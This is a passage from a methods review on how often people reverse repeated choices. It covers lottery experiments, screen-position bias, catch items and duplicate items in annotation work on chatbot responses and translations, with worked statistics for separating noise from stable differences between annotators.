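After collecting data, researchers can estimate the uncertainty without guessing c by repeatedly drawing people at random, with replacement, keeping each person's answers together, and recalculating the rate each time. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used this method, called a clustered bootstrap, and reported 66.2% agreement between annotators, with a 95% interval of 61.8% to 70.7%. Before collecting data, researchers can simulate the test. Wilcox built 1,000 artificial choosers from an earlier experiment with 501 students and ran the planned analysis on samples of different sizes. A sample of about 200 people gave a 90% chance of detecting an influence of one choice on the next.

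### Screen position

A preference for one side of the screen can raise or lower the reversal rate, depending on whether the options swap sides. Suppose a person's scaled gap is 1, and placing an option on the left adds 0.5 to the log odds that they choose it. They then pick the better option 82% of the time when it's on the left and 62% of the time when it's on the right.

| First and second position of the better option | Reversal rate | Scaled gap from the formula |
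|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Left, then right | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Either, with no side bias | 0.39 | 1.00 |

This person looks more decisive than they are if the order is kept, and less decisive than they are if it is swapped. But if the better option had started on the right and stayed there, the reversal rate would have been 0.47.

Researchers should randomize which option starts on the left, randomize whether the sides swap on the repeat, and record both positions. They can then estimate how often choices change when the order is kept and when it is swapped. In this example, with random starting positions, those rates are 0.38 for kept orders and 0.42 for swapped ones. The difference equals the square of the gap between the two choice probabilities, (0.82 − 0.62)², so researchers can also use it to estimate the size of the bias.

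Randomizing the order of the options without modelling position leaves a small error. *OSCAR* (2026), which studies AI judges but uses the same logit algebra, shows that averaging over both orders removes the bias towards one side but still makes choices look less sensitive to quality than they are. For a bias of 0.5 and options close in quality, the estimated sensitivity is about 6% too low. Adding a position term to the logit model fixes this.

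Overall side bias is easier to detect from the share of left-hand choices than from reversals. In the example, this share would be about 60% instead of 50%, while the two reversal rates would differ by only 0.04. That difference would reach two standard errors only after roughly 1,300 repeats of each kind. But the overall share misses biases that cancel out across people. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people picked the second response almost exactly half the time when the order was random. This makes a large shared bias unlikely, but some people could still lean left while others lean right. These opposite biases would not cancel in the difference between the reversal rates, because it depends on the square of each person's bias.

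Position probably matters most on hard pairs. Reviewers in *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025) picked which of several space images looked most like a reference image, and favoured images placed close to it. The effect was small overall but clearest when the candidates were very similar. The researchers suspect that reviewers chose by position when no candidate seemed a better match.

### Catch items

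A high reversal rate can mean that the pairs are close or that people aren't reading them. Catch items, which are pairs with an obvious right answer, help distinguish the two. A catch item might pair a gamble with one that is better in every respect, or a relevant reply with a reply to a different question. Attentive people nearly always get these right, however hard the other pairs are, while someone clicking at random gets half of them wrong. If people fail 3% of catch items, around 6% of their answers may be random clicks, which would raise a reversal rate of 0.25 to about 0.28.

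Two identical responses can also serve as a catch item, but only if the question has a right answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, for example, raters gave identical pairs the top similarity score in 46 of 48 ratings. When people must say which response is better, neither answer is wrong, so identical pairs measure side bias instead. Adding a "no preference" option doesn't make them a reliable attention check either. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues call it well established that a sizable share of people report a preference between identical samples.

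Identifying careless individuals takes more catch items than measuring the overall rate of carelessness. In their first experiment, Spicer and colleagues showed three obvious pairs four times each and excluded the 11 of 166 people who got fewer than 10 of the 12 right. Someone clicking at random would pass that test 2% of the time, but would get both answers right on a two-item test a quarter of the time.

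Strict rules also remove attentive people. MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues, in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*, found that 34 of 201 people in a health survey failed validity checks. When asked about their choices, about 40% of those who failed gave reasons other than inattention or mental shortcuts. Some failures are ordinary noise. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* found significantly more failures than expected from noisy choice in only 2 of 15 choice sets.

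Repeated questions are a poor way to screen out inattentive people, because attentive people also often reverse their answers when the options are close. *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data* looked at up to six kinds of check in 55 datasets, and people failed the repeated question most often. Excluding people who reverse would also lower the reversal rate that the repeats are meant to measure. In *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, Jonker, Roudijk and Maas found that both repeated questions and pairs with an obviously better option were unreliable for screening. A test based on how well a fitted choice model predicts each person's answers did better in all but one scenario, and it needs no extra questions.

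### An example plan

Suppose a team wants to know how noisy people are when they choose between two chatbot responses. The team prepares 210 pairs and uses a pretest with other people to sort them into 70 easy, 70 medium and 70 hard ones. It then recruits 100 people, each of whom sees 57 screens in one session:

- 5 practice pairs
- 42 main pairs, 14 from each group, so that 20 people see each pair
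- 6 duplicates, two from each group
- 4 catch items in which one response is plainly better

Each duplicate appears at least 20 screens after the original, and the 36 main pairs that don't return serve as fillers. The software randomizes which side each response starts on. In each group, one duplicate keeps the original sides and the other swaps them. People have to choose a response and then say whether they had a real preference. The session would take around 40 minutes at the pace of the annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, who rated 41 or 42 items in each of two rounds in about an hour.

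This gives 600 repeats, or 200 per group. The table shows the expected precision if the reversal rates match the guesses and the correlation is 0.1 both between repeats from the same person and between repeats of the same pair. Together, these correlations multiply the variance by about 1.3.

| Group | Guessed reversal rate | Scaled gap |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 2.89 ± 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 1.76 ± 0.20 |
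| Hard | 0.40 ± 0.04 | 0.96 ± 0.22 |

The average rate over all three groups would have a standard error of about 0.02. The 4,800 answers to main pairs and duplicates would be enough to estimate the share of left-hand choices to within one or two percentage points. The 400 catch answers would be enough to estimate overall carelessness well, but four per person are too few to judge individuals with confidence. A rule that flags anyone who fails at least two would catch only 69% of people who click at random, so the team should report its results both with and without the people it flags. The team would need about 400 people and 840 pairs to halve the errors in the table.

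## How often people reverse repeated lottery choices

Most of the evidence on repeated choices comes from lotteries, because researchers can state a lottery's prizes and odds in full. A 40% chance of $10 is the same every time it is offered, and a person who has seen it once has nothing more to learn about it. But someone who orders soup on Monday and salad on Tuesday may just not want soup twice in a row. Lotteries also make it easy to pay people real money, because researchers can draw one at random and play it on the spot.

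Economists who repeated lottery choices were mostly testing expected utility theory and its rivals, and they needed to know how much noise to allow for. Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, gave pairs of gambles to MBA students at the Wharton School. For certain combinations of two related pairs, expected utility theory predicts that a person will choose the safer gamble in both or the riskier gamble in both. In one such combination, 83% of 58 students did. Whether the other 17% count against the theory depends on how often people change their answer to an identical question. Among students who saw the same pair twice in a row, 86.7% gave the same answer, so noise could account for most of the 17%. But noise should break the predicted pattern about equally often in both directions, and 14% of the students broke it in one direction while 3% broke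 it in the other.

The same experiment suggests that people take these questions seriously even though most of their choices are never played for money. After drawing the pair that would count, Camerer let 80 students change their choice before playing the gamble, and only two did. If the students had been answering carelessly because each question was unlikely to matter, more of them should have changed their choice once they knew which question counted.

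### Five experiments from 1989 to 1998

Each of Camerer's students answered 12 different pairs and saw one of them a second time. Of the 348 students with a usable repeat, 31.6% reversed their choice. Because each student had only one repeat, this figure is both the share of students who reversed and the share of repeated choices that changed.

Camerer called the rate "distressingly close" to the 50% that random choice would produce, but many pairs were hard to choose between. One pair offered $5 for certain or a gamble with an 80% chance of $5, a 10% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of nothing. Both options pay $5 on average. In eight of each student's 12 pairs, the two gambles differed in risk but not in average payoff. The students also couldn't say they were indifferent, so some reversals probably came from students who didn't mind which gamble they got.

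Playing a gamble for real money had no detectable effect on reversals. Students who played one for stakes of up to $10 reversed about as often as those who received a flat $2 and never played. Moving the gambles to opposite sides of the page had no detectable effect either. Students reversed more often when more pairs separated the repeat from the original. When the repeat came immediately after the original, 4 of 30 students reversed (13%), though with so few students the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 30%. Camerer's figures imply a rate of 28% with one to three pairs in between and 35% with four or more.

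Camerer cites a reversal rate of 26.5% from a 1987 paper by Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, but doesn't say whether this is a share of people or of choices. The paper was probably an early version of Starmer and Sugden (1989), *Violations of the independence axiom in common ratio problems*. They presented that work at a symposium in 1987 and thank Camerer for his comments in the 1989 paper.

The clearest count comes from Loomes and Sugden (1998), who had people answer every question twice in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*. *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) reports that the 92 participants changed their answer in 676 of 3,680 repeated choices (18.4%), across 40 pairs in which neither lottery was better in every respect.

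People reversed 7.3 times on average, so the share of people who ever reversed was probably much higher than 18.4%. Like the 18.4%, Camerer's 31.6% is a share of repeated choices rather than of people.

Two other experiments from these years are often cited as evidence for noisy choice. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked 100 questions on two occasions and used the answers to compare theories of choice under risk. Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, used choice errors to test common assumptions about how choice probabilities vary between people and questions. Loomes and colleagues cite both, along with the three experiments above and some older ones, when they write that switching rates of 15% to 30% are not uncommon. They don't break the range down by experiment, and Camerer's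 31.6% is just above it.

According to Wilcox, the repeats in Orme and Hey's experiment were days apart, while those in the other four experiments were minutes apart. Someone's finances or mood might change over several days, but such changes can hardly explain a reversal within a single session.

### What happens with more practice

Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, tested whether noise fades with experience. If it does, economists could wait for choices to settle and then see more clearly which theory describes them best. Participants answered the same questions five times over several days, choosing between gambles with prizes of £0, £50, £100 and £150. Spicer and colleagues report that participants gave the same answer in adjacent rounds 89.8% of the time, a reversal rate of 10.2%.

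People generally became more consistent from round to round, but they differed a lot. Some people's choices became less noisy until one theory fit them best, while others' stayed noisy through all five rounds, so their underlying preferences remained hard to identify. The average of 10.2% covers both groups.

Spicer and colleagues suspected that the experiments might cause some of the measured noise. Researchers usually shuffle the questions in each round, and a gamble may look better or worse depending on what came just before it. If so, people would reverse their choices less often when the questions were repeated in the same order.

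Their first experiment used gambles adapted from Hey's, with much smaller prizes of −£1, £1, £3 and £5. Each person went through the full set four times in one session, without learning the outcome of any gamble. The first and third rounds used one order, and the second and fourth used another. The main analysis covered 155 people and 47 pairs of gambles. When two of a person's answers to the same pair were compared, they matched 80.7% of the time, a reversal rate of 19.3%.

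Keeping the same order made no difference, with the data favouring no effect over some effect by about 100 to 1. Each additional round of separation cut the odds of agreement by about 16%, which lowers an agreement rate of around 80% by just under three percentage points.

Agreement also rose with experience, mostly early on. When Spicer and colleagues compared adjacent rounds but excluded the first pair, the remaining rise was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that people needed one round to learn the range of gambles and changed little after that.

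People who became more consistent didn't get better at finding the gamble with the higher average payoff. The share of choices that favored this gamble fell by a little under two percentage points per round, and 88% of people chose it less often as the session went on. They increasingly took the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst prize. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a cautious person may willingly give up some average payoff for safety. Spicer and colleagues therefore also fitted a utility curve, which allows for caution, to each person's choices. The curves matched people's choices better than any other rule they tried, but the match didn't reliably improve over the session.

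In the first experiment, rounds with the same order were always two rounds apart, so the effect of distance could have hidden a benefit from keeping the order. The second experiment fixed this by varying which rounds shared an order. It was also much longer, with 12 rounds over three days. Its gambles came from several earlier studies so that they would be more typical of the field. Only 28 people and 72 pairs of gambles remained in the analysis, but each pair allowed 66 comparisons between rounds instead of six.

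Agreement was 76.0%, so the reversal rate was 24.0%. Spicer and colleagues think agreement was lower than in the first experiment because more of the comparisons were between rounds that were far apart. With experience held constant, their estimate of the distance effect implies agreement of about 78% between adjacent rounds and 71% between rounds 11 apart. They note that Glöckner and Pachur (2012), who repeated some of the same pairs once, found 79% agreement. As before, keeping the order the same made no difference.

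This time, people kept becoming more consistent after the first few rounds, but they again became no more likely to pick the gamble with the higher average payoff. Instead, they became slightly more likely to pick the one whose worst outcome was less bad, by about 0.3 percentage points per round.

Spicer and colleagues included two pairs in which one gamble was better in every respect. Over the 12 rounds, people became slightly less likely to pick the better gamble in these pairs, even as their other choices became more consistent. This makes it especially doubtful that growing consistency meant better choices. People also answered faster over time. They may have become tired or bored and fallen back on a simple rule, which gives the same answer every time and takes less effort than weighing up each gamble. The experiment can't separate this from ordinary practice, because every round repeated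 the same questions. Either way, the lower reversal rate from later rounds isn't necessarily a better guide to how precisely people know what they want.

### Comparing the rates

The table lists the experiments with a reversal rate of their own, from highest to lowest.

| Experiment | Design | Time between answers | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer | 348 people, one repeated pair each, shown twice | Minutes | 31.6% |
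| Starmer and Sugden | Pairs shown twice | Minutes | 26.5% |
| Spicer and colleagues, second experiment | 28 people, 72 pairs, shown 12 times | Minutes to days | 24.0% |
| Spicer and colleagues, first experiment | 155 people, 47 pairs, shown 4 times | One session | 19.3% |
| Loomes and Sugden | 92 people, 40 pairs, shown twice | Minutes | 18.4% |
| Hey | Pairs shown 5 times, adjacent rounds compared | Days | 10.2% |

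The time between repetitions doesn't explain why some experiments found higher reversal rates than others. The experiment with the lowest rate ran over several days, while the one with the highest rate had people answer a short questionnaire in class.

The conversion formula turns Camerer's reversal rate into a scaled gap of 1.41, Loomes and Sugden's into 2.17 and Hey's into 2.87. If every pair in a set had been equally difficult, people would have picked their favoured gamble 80%, 90% and 95% of the time, respectively. The pairs weren't equally difficult, so each figure describes only its question set as a whole.

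The scaled gap for Hey's experiment is about twice the one for Camerer's. This would mean that Hey's participants were twice as precise, with a β twice as high, only if the average utility gap was the same in both question sets, and there is no reason to think it was. Most of Camerer's pairs offered two gambles with the same average payoff, and the most anyone could win was $10, except in the hypothetical questions about large sums. Hey's prizes went up to £150.

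A made-up example shows how much the question set can matter. Suppose two people have the same tastes, but one has a β of 1 and the other, who is more careful, has a β of 2. Each answers four close pairs, with utility gaps of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and four wider pairs, with gaps of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The logit rule gives these average reversal rates:

| Question set | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close pairs | 34% | 18% |
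| Wider pairs | 9% | 1% |

The noisier person's two reversal rates differ by about as much as Camerer's and Hey's. If one laboratory tested the careful person on the close pairs and another tested the noisier person on the wider pairs, the careful person would seem twice as noisy.

Real people's reversal rates also depend heavily on the pairs, as Agranov and Ortoleva's hard and easy questions showed. The contrast is even sharper among Loomes and Sugden's 92 participants. Besides 40 ordinary pairs, they chose twice between the lotteries in each of five pairs where one lottery was better in every respect, usually because it had a slightly higher chance of the best prize and a slightly lower chance of the worst. They chose the worse lottery in only 13 of 920 choices. Even if each of those choices caused a separate reversal, the reversal rate on these pairs would be 2.8%, compared with 18.4%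 on the ordinary pairs.

These five pairs were easy because nobody had to weigh a bigger prize against a better chance of winning, not because a lot of money was at stake. Loomes and colleagues point out that the average payoffs were mostly closer together in these pairs than in the ordinary ones, so a researcher who judged difficulty by the difference in average payoff would have rated many of them among the hardest.

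Spicer and colleagues found mixed evidence that people choose more consistently when the average payoffs of two gambles are further apart. The effect was clear in their first experiment, where all the gambles used the same few prizes. In the second, with a much wider variety of gambles, one statistical test found a small effect in the same direction and another favoured no effect by about 12 to 1. The difference in average payoff may therefore be a reasonable way to match pairs for difficulty within a set of similar gambles, but it is a poor way to match one set with another.

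Reusing another experiment's pairs doesn't guarantee a similar reversal rate either. Spicer and colleagues adapted Hey's gambles for their first experiment and describe their 80.7% agreement as slightly below Hey's 89.8%, but their reversal rate of 19.3% is almost twice Hey's 10.2%. Part of the difference arises because Hey's figure covers only adjacent rounds. However, their estimate of the distance effect suggests that counting only adjacent rounds would raise their agreement rate to only about 82%.

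The smaller prizes may explain more of the difference. If people's noise stayed the same in money terms, smaller prizes would shrink the scaled gaps and people would reverse more often. But Spicer and colleagues also showed the odds as fractions instead of Hey's divided circles, and ran four rounds in a single session instead of five over several days. To find out how much each change contributed, someone would have to give the same people both versions.

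## Duplicate items in annotation work

Companies and researchers pay people to compare chatbot responses, score translations and mark texts as offensive, often hundreds of items at a time. This makes repeat tests easy to add, because the team only has to put a few duplicate items in the queue, which are items the same annotator sees more than once.

### How a duplicate check works

The software repeats some already labelled items later in the same annotator's queue and hides the earlier labels. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that duplicates make up 5% to 8% of each annotator's items. It recommends choosing them at random from every type of content and repeating them after at least 20 other items or, where possible, in a later session. In the paper's example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label. Duplicating 5% of the items adds 500 labels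 and raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250.

The team then compares each annotator's first and second labels to calculate a self-agreement rate, and averages the rates over all annotators to describe the dataset. The team can also calculate a rate for each item, but only if many annotators see the same duplicate. When the software draws duplicates at random, most items come back to one annotator or none. To find confusing items, a team should therefore choose a few dozen and repeat them for everyone.

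A team can use the results to remove annotators, rewrite unclear instructions, or give some labels less weight when training a model. The second labels should usually stay out of the training data, because otherwise the repeated items count twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left its 75 repeats out of both training and evaluation.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 duplicates per annotator for a reliable estimate of individual consistency, which seems optimistic. With 20 duplicates and a true reversal rate of 25%, the estimate's standard error is about 10 percentage points. A team that removes everyone who changes at least 8 of 20 answers in a two-option task will lose 10% of the annotators whose true rate is 25% and keep 13% of the people who click at random. At a duplication rate of 5%, an annotator also has to label 400 items to see 20 duplicates. Someone who labels only 50 items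 will see two or three.

### Removing careless people and measuring careful ones

Teams use duplicates both to find careless annotators and to measure how noisy careful annotators are. If a team removes annotators who answer duplicates inconsistently and then measures noise on the same duplicates, the remaining annotators look more consistent than they are.

Suppose every annotator has a true reversal rate of 25% and sees 20 duplicates, and the team keeps only the people who match their earlier answer at least 16 times. About 41% of the annotators pass, but only by luck, since they all have the same true rate. Their reversal rate on those duplicates is 16%, so the conversion formula gives a scaled gap of 2.35 instead of the correct 1.76.

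The simplest solution is to use catch items, which have an obvious right answer, to decide whom to remove, and to use the duplicates only to measure noise. A team without catch items can split the duplicates, using the first ten to decide who stays and the other ten to measure noise among those people. In the example, the second ten would correctly show a reversal rate of 25%. If annotators do differ in consistency, the people who stay will have a lower reversal rate on the second ten than the whole group would. That lower rate is still the right one for the final dataset if the dataset includes only their labels.

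*SSA-COMET* (2025), a project on judging translations for under-resourced African languages, filtered its evaluators by selecting the best two for each language pair. The four selection criteria included self-consistency and more than 80% agreement between the two evaluators. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but any later measurement of these evaluators' consistency describes people who were chosen partly for being consistent.

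Filtering can also remove careful annotators whose duplicates happen to be mostly close calls. Drawing duplicates from every type of content reduces this problem, but a set of 20 can still contain too many close calls by chance.

### Who reports self-agreement

Researchers in natural language processing rarely report how often annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the field's main archive in September 2022 and found only 56 papers that did, out of more than 80,000. Many of the rest involved no human labelling, but 56 is still very few. Of the 56, 15 didn't give enough detail to work out how long annotators waited between labels, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. Where the papers gave a reason for repeating items, it was usually quality control, and none suggested that inconsistency might be informative in itself.

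More than half of the 56 papers were about machine translation, where people regularly score the output of many competing systems. The field's annual contest, WMT, has changed its scoring method several times, and researchers have used repeated items to compare the methods. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) introduced a method in which annotators mark the errors in a translation and then score it from 0 to 100. They ran it twice with different groups of annotators to measure how well people agreed with each other. The 2025 contest used this method for its human evaluation, according to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025).

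Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested a revised version on English-to-Japanese translations from that contest. They included the duplicates in the list of systems. Annotators scored the output of four systems plus an extra copy of one translation in the smaller trial, and ten systems plus two extra copies in the larger one. The annotators were professional translators, and a second set scored everything again.

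Depending on the screen layout, an annotator's two scores for the same translation differed by an average of 5.5 to 14.1 points, while two annotators' scores differed by 13.4 to 20.0 points. The first range probably underestimates the noise, because annotators may have recognized the copies. They saw all the translations of a document under the same layout and could go back to change earlier scores.

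Annotators' scores also differ for reasons unrelated to which translation is better. If one translator scores every text ten points lower than a colleague does, they disagree on every score but rank the translations identically.

### Separating noise from differences in taste

Comparing how often annotators reverse their own choices with how often they disagree with each other shows how much of the disagreement is noise. Suppose half the annotators pick response A over response B with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.3. When shown the same pair twice, the first group reverses its choices 18% of the time and the second 42%, for an average of 30%. Across both groups, people pick A 60% of the time, so two randomly drawn people disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time.

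If everyone had the same choice probability, two people would disagree exactly as often as one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. The extra 18 percentage points therefore come from stable differences between the two groups. In general, if D is the rate of disagreement between people, and repeated answers are independent,

D − r = 2 × Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of the choice probability across people. In the example, each group's probability is 0.3 away from the average, so the variance is 0.09 and the difference is 0.18. When there are more than two labels, D − r equals the sum of the variances of the label probabilities.

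This subtraction also works on rates averaged over many items, unlike the conversion to a scaled gap, because the difference between two averages equals the average difference. The two rates must come from the same items and the same people, so a team that repeats only contested items can't compare the result with disagreement across the whole dataset.

Two annotators can differ consistently even if their tastes are the same, because they may interpret a criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could apply their own reading consistently. Duplicates can show that two people differ reliably, but the team has to ask them why.

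Without duplicates, researchers can easily misread disagreement between people. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers, then left out one person whose agreement with the others (0.49) was lower than the others' agreement among themselves (0.56). That person may have been careless or had different standards. Self-agreement would help distinguish the two, because a careless annotator should also disagree with their own earlier answers.

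A model can match experts' choices more often than experts match each other, though human agreement is also commonly misread as a limit on what a model can achieve. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper treats this as a practical upper bound for a model trained on their labels. A model that always picks the more popular report would match a randomly chosen expert between 71% and 83% of the time. The rate would be as low as 71% only if experts were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair.

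A model that was also given the expert's identity could do better still, but only to the extent that the disagreement reflects stable differences between experts. Duplicates would show how much improvement is possible from this.

### Relabelling contested items after two weeks

The two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues covered four tasks. Annotators marked texts as offensive or not, labelled their sentiment, judged whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and decided whether an expression referred to something (anaphora). Each task had 50 contested items. Thirty crowdworkers started the first task, but only 16 completed both rounds of all four.

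| Task | Agreement with self | Agreement with others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 |
| Anaphora | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 |
| Overall | 74.2% | 66.7% | 7.5 |

Two annotators labeling the same item disagreed 33.3% of the time, and a single annotator labeling an item twice gave a different label 25.8% of the time. If the repeats were independent, noise within individuals accounts for about three quarters of the disagreement between people. Without the repeats, a reader might have attributed all of the disagreement to different points of view.

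Abercrombie and colleagues expected offensive language and sentiment to be more subjective than the two linguistic tasks, but stable differences between people were by far the largest for entailment. Perhaps some people consistently require a strict logical connection, while others accept a likely one. The experiment can't test this explanation. These figures all come from contested items, so ordinary items would probably produce less disagreement of both kinds.

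The noise was spread across annotators rather than concentrated in a few. Individual self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. Each person relabelled 200 items, so chance would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points even if everyone were equally consistent. Removing the least consistent people would therefore have improved the labels very little.

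Abercrombie and colleagues also propose a table for interpreting the two kinds of agreement, which they call the reliability-stability matrix:

| | People disagree with each other | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree with themselves** | Different but stable points of view | Straightforward item |
| **People disagree with themselves** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Systematic errors, or opinions that shifted between rounds |

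In their data, 40% of the items fell in the straightforward cell, 36.5% in the ambiguous one, 14.5% in the one for different points of view, and 9% in the last one, which they had expected to be the rarest. If answers are independent and opinions don't shift, people can't on average agree with each other more than with themselves. Items can still end up in that last cell by chance or because of where the researchers draw the line between high and low agreement.

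Abercrombie and colleagues tested this table by having two experts sort the items, but the experts' categories did not explain the agreement rates (p = 0.26).

The test failed to validate the table, but it was too weak to be strong evidence against it. The two experts often disagreed about which items were subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.47 for entailment but only 0.02 for anaphora. Each item's position in the table was also uncertain. With 16 annotators, an item's self-agreement has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the standard deviation across items was only 16 points, so many items were probably in the wrong cell.

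The table seems more useful for whole datasets than for single items, because averaging over many items removes most of this sampling error. To classify single items reliably, a team would need far more than 16 people to relabel each one.

### Repeated judgments of AI responses

Few studies have repeated people's judgments of AI responses, and those that have are small. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

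These people judged answers to questions they had asked a chatbot themselves, so the labels reflect their preferences better than an outside annotator's guesses would. The researchers also picked pairs of substantially different answers. This might make the choices easier than in a typical dataset, although two very different answers can still be equally appealing.

The 32.0% of comparisons that changed can include ties as well as reversals, because all 75 pairs had received a clear preference the first time and every move to "about the same" counted as a change. In the main dataset, 18% of answers were ties. If ties were as common on the repeat, they would account for about 14 of the 24 changes. That would leave about 10 true reversals in 61 comparisons, or 16%, and give a scaled gap of about 2.3 instead of the 1.39 from the raw figure. Ties were probably rarer than this among pairs that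 had first received a clear preference, so the true reversal rate may lie between 16% and 32%.

People were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, where eight annotators each repeated their five-point similarity ratings for three pairs of responses. Across the 24 repeats, the rating for overall similarity was identical in 16, the rating for form in 18 and the rating for meaning in 19. No rating changed by more than one point. Two different annotators rating the same pair differed by more than one point in 16% to 22% of cases.

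This suggests that the annotators had stable but different standards, though 24 repeats are too few to be sure. Even if 10% of repeated ratings moved by more than one point, a sample of 24 would include no such changes about 8% of the time. Similarity also differs from preference, since someone can be sure that two responses are alike without knowing which they prefer.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before deciding how to combine different people's preferences. They looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses out of 100, they found 44 cases in which someone gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello".

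The examples can't provide a reversal rate because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The paper's broader estimates for PRISM don't establish one either. Scores were inconsistent in 19.9% of 683 pairs in the main analysis and in 54.9% of 43,933 pairs in a robustness check, although both used the same threshold for prompt similarity. PRISM wasn't designed as a repeat test, and the same exchange may have come up in different conversations, where it deserved different scores.

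PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, contains no exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues instead compared three pairs of prompts they judged to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

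However, the average rating for the reactor request fell from 79.6 to 64.7 between the two wordings. If the differences had been only noise, the averages should have been about the same. So at least some annotators were reacting to the wording, which a test with identical items would not have detected.

In its most prominent results, the paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. But the 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

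These results also don't come from repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and called annotators inconsistent if their ratings varied about as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts. An annotator who judges requests by severity, whatever their theme, could score poorly on this measure even if they would give a repeated prompt the same rating every time. Such annotators may well rate mild prompts as less harmful, so filtering them out could remove a real point of view. Repeating prompts would show whether the annotators who rated prompts as less harmful were also less stable.

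### Ties and more than two labels

The formula for converting a reversal rate into a scaled gap works only with two possible answers. With three labels, someone who answers at random changes their answer two thirds of the time, so a rate above one half no longer means something is wrong.

The rate at which people change their answers also can't determine the probabilities of three answers. Suppose one person picks A half the time, B half the time and never declares a tie. Another picks A two thirds of the time, B one sixth of the time and declares a tie one sixth of the time. Both change their answer on 50% of repeats, but the first has no preference, while the second picks A four times as often as B.

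Ties can account for much of the apparent disagreement between annotators. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the disagreements among the five remaining annotators were cases where one chose a tie and the other had a clear preference. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68.

Researchers should therefore count changes between A and B separately from changes into or out of a tie. If they need a scaled gap, they can keep only the repeats where the person picked a side both times. Suppose someone picks A 60% of the time, B 15% of the time and a tie 25% of the time. A makes up 80% of the answers that aren't ties, so 32% of the remaining repeats are reversals, and the formula gives a scaled gap of 1.39.

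Dropping ties tends to overestimate the gap between options. People are more likely to declare a tie when the options are close, so the hardest pairs are excluded most often. Even on a single pair, ties remove many of the hesitant answers in which noise would have led someone to pick the less favoured option. An ordered logit model deals with this by treating a tie as a perceived gap smaller than some threshold, and estimating the gap and the threshold together. If the true scaled gap is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, a person declares a tie about 20% of the time, and the decisive answers alone give a gap of 1.23. With more thresholds, the same model can handle a five-point scale from "much better" to "much worse".

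When the labels have no natural order, as with types of error, researchers can estimate the probability of each label, but only by presenting the item more than twice. A chance-corrected measure is enough to compare consistency across tasks. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) coded each pair of translations as better, equal or worse and used Krippendorff's α to measure agreement between annotators. The same coding works for one annotator's repeated answers, although α can't be converted into a scaled gap.

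Scores from 0 to 100 need a different approach, because small changes in a score may not affect which option a person prefers. A team can have both outputs in a pair scored again and count how often their order flips. The two-option formula then applies, as long as the team treats equal scores as ties.

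## Memory, anchoring and changes of mind between the two answers

Converting a reversal rate into a scaled gap assumes that the first answer doesn't influence the second and that the choice probability stays the same. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which lowers the reversal rate and makes them look less noisy than they are, but someone whose preference changes between the two occasions reverses more often and looks noisier.

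The two distortions can also cancel out. Suppose people pick their favoured option 80% of the time, so their true reversal rate is 0.32. If 10% of their second answers copy the first, and in 10% of the remaining cases they have come to favour the other option just as strongly, the observed rate is still 0.32.

### Recalling the first answer

In the simplest model of recall, a share m of second answers copies the first and the rest are fresh choices. Copied answers never reverse, so

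observed rate = (1 − m)r

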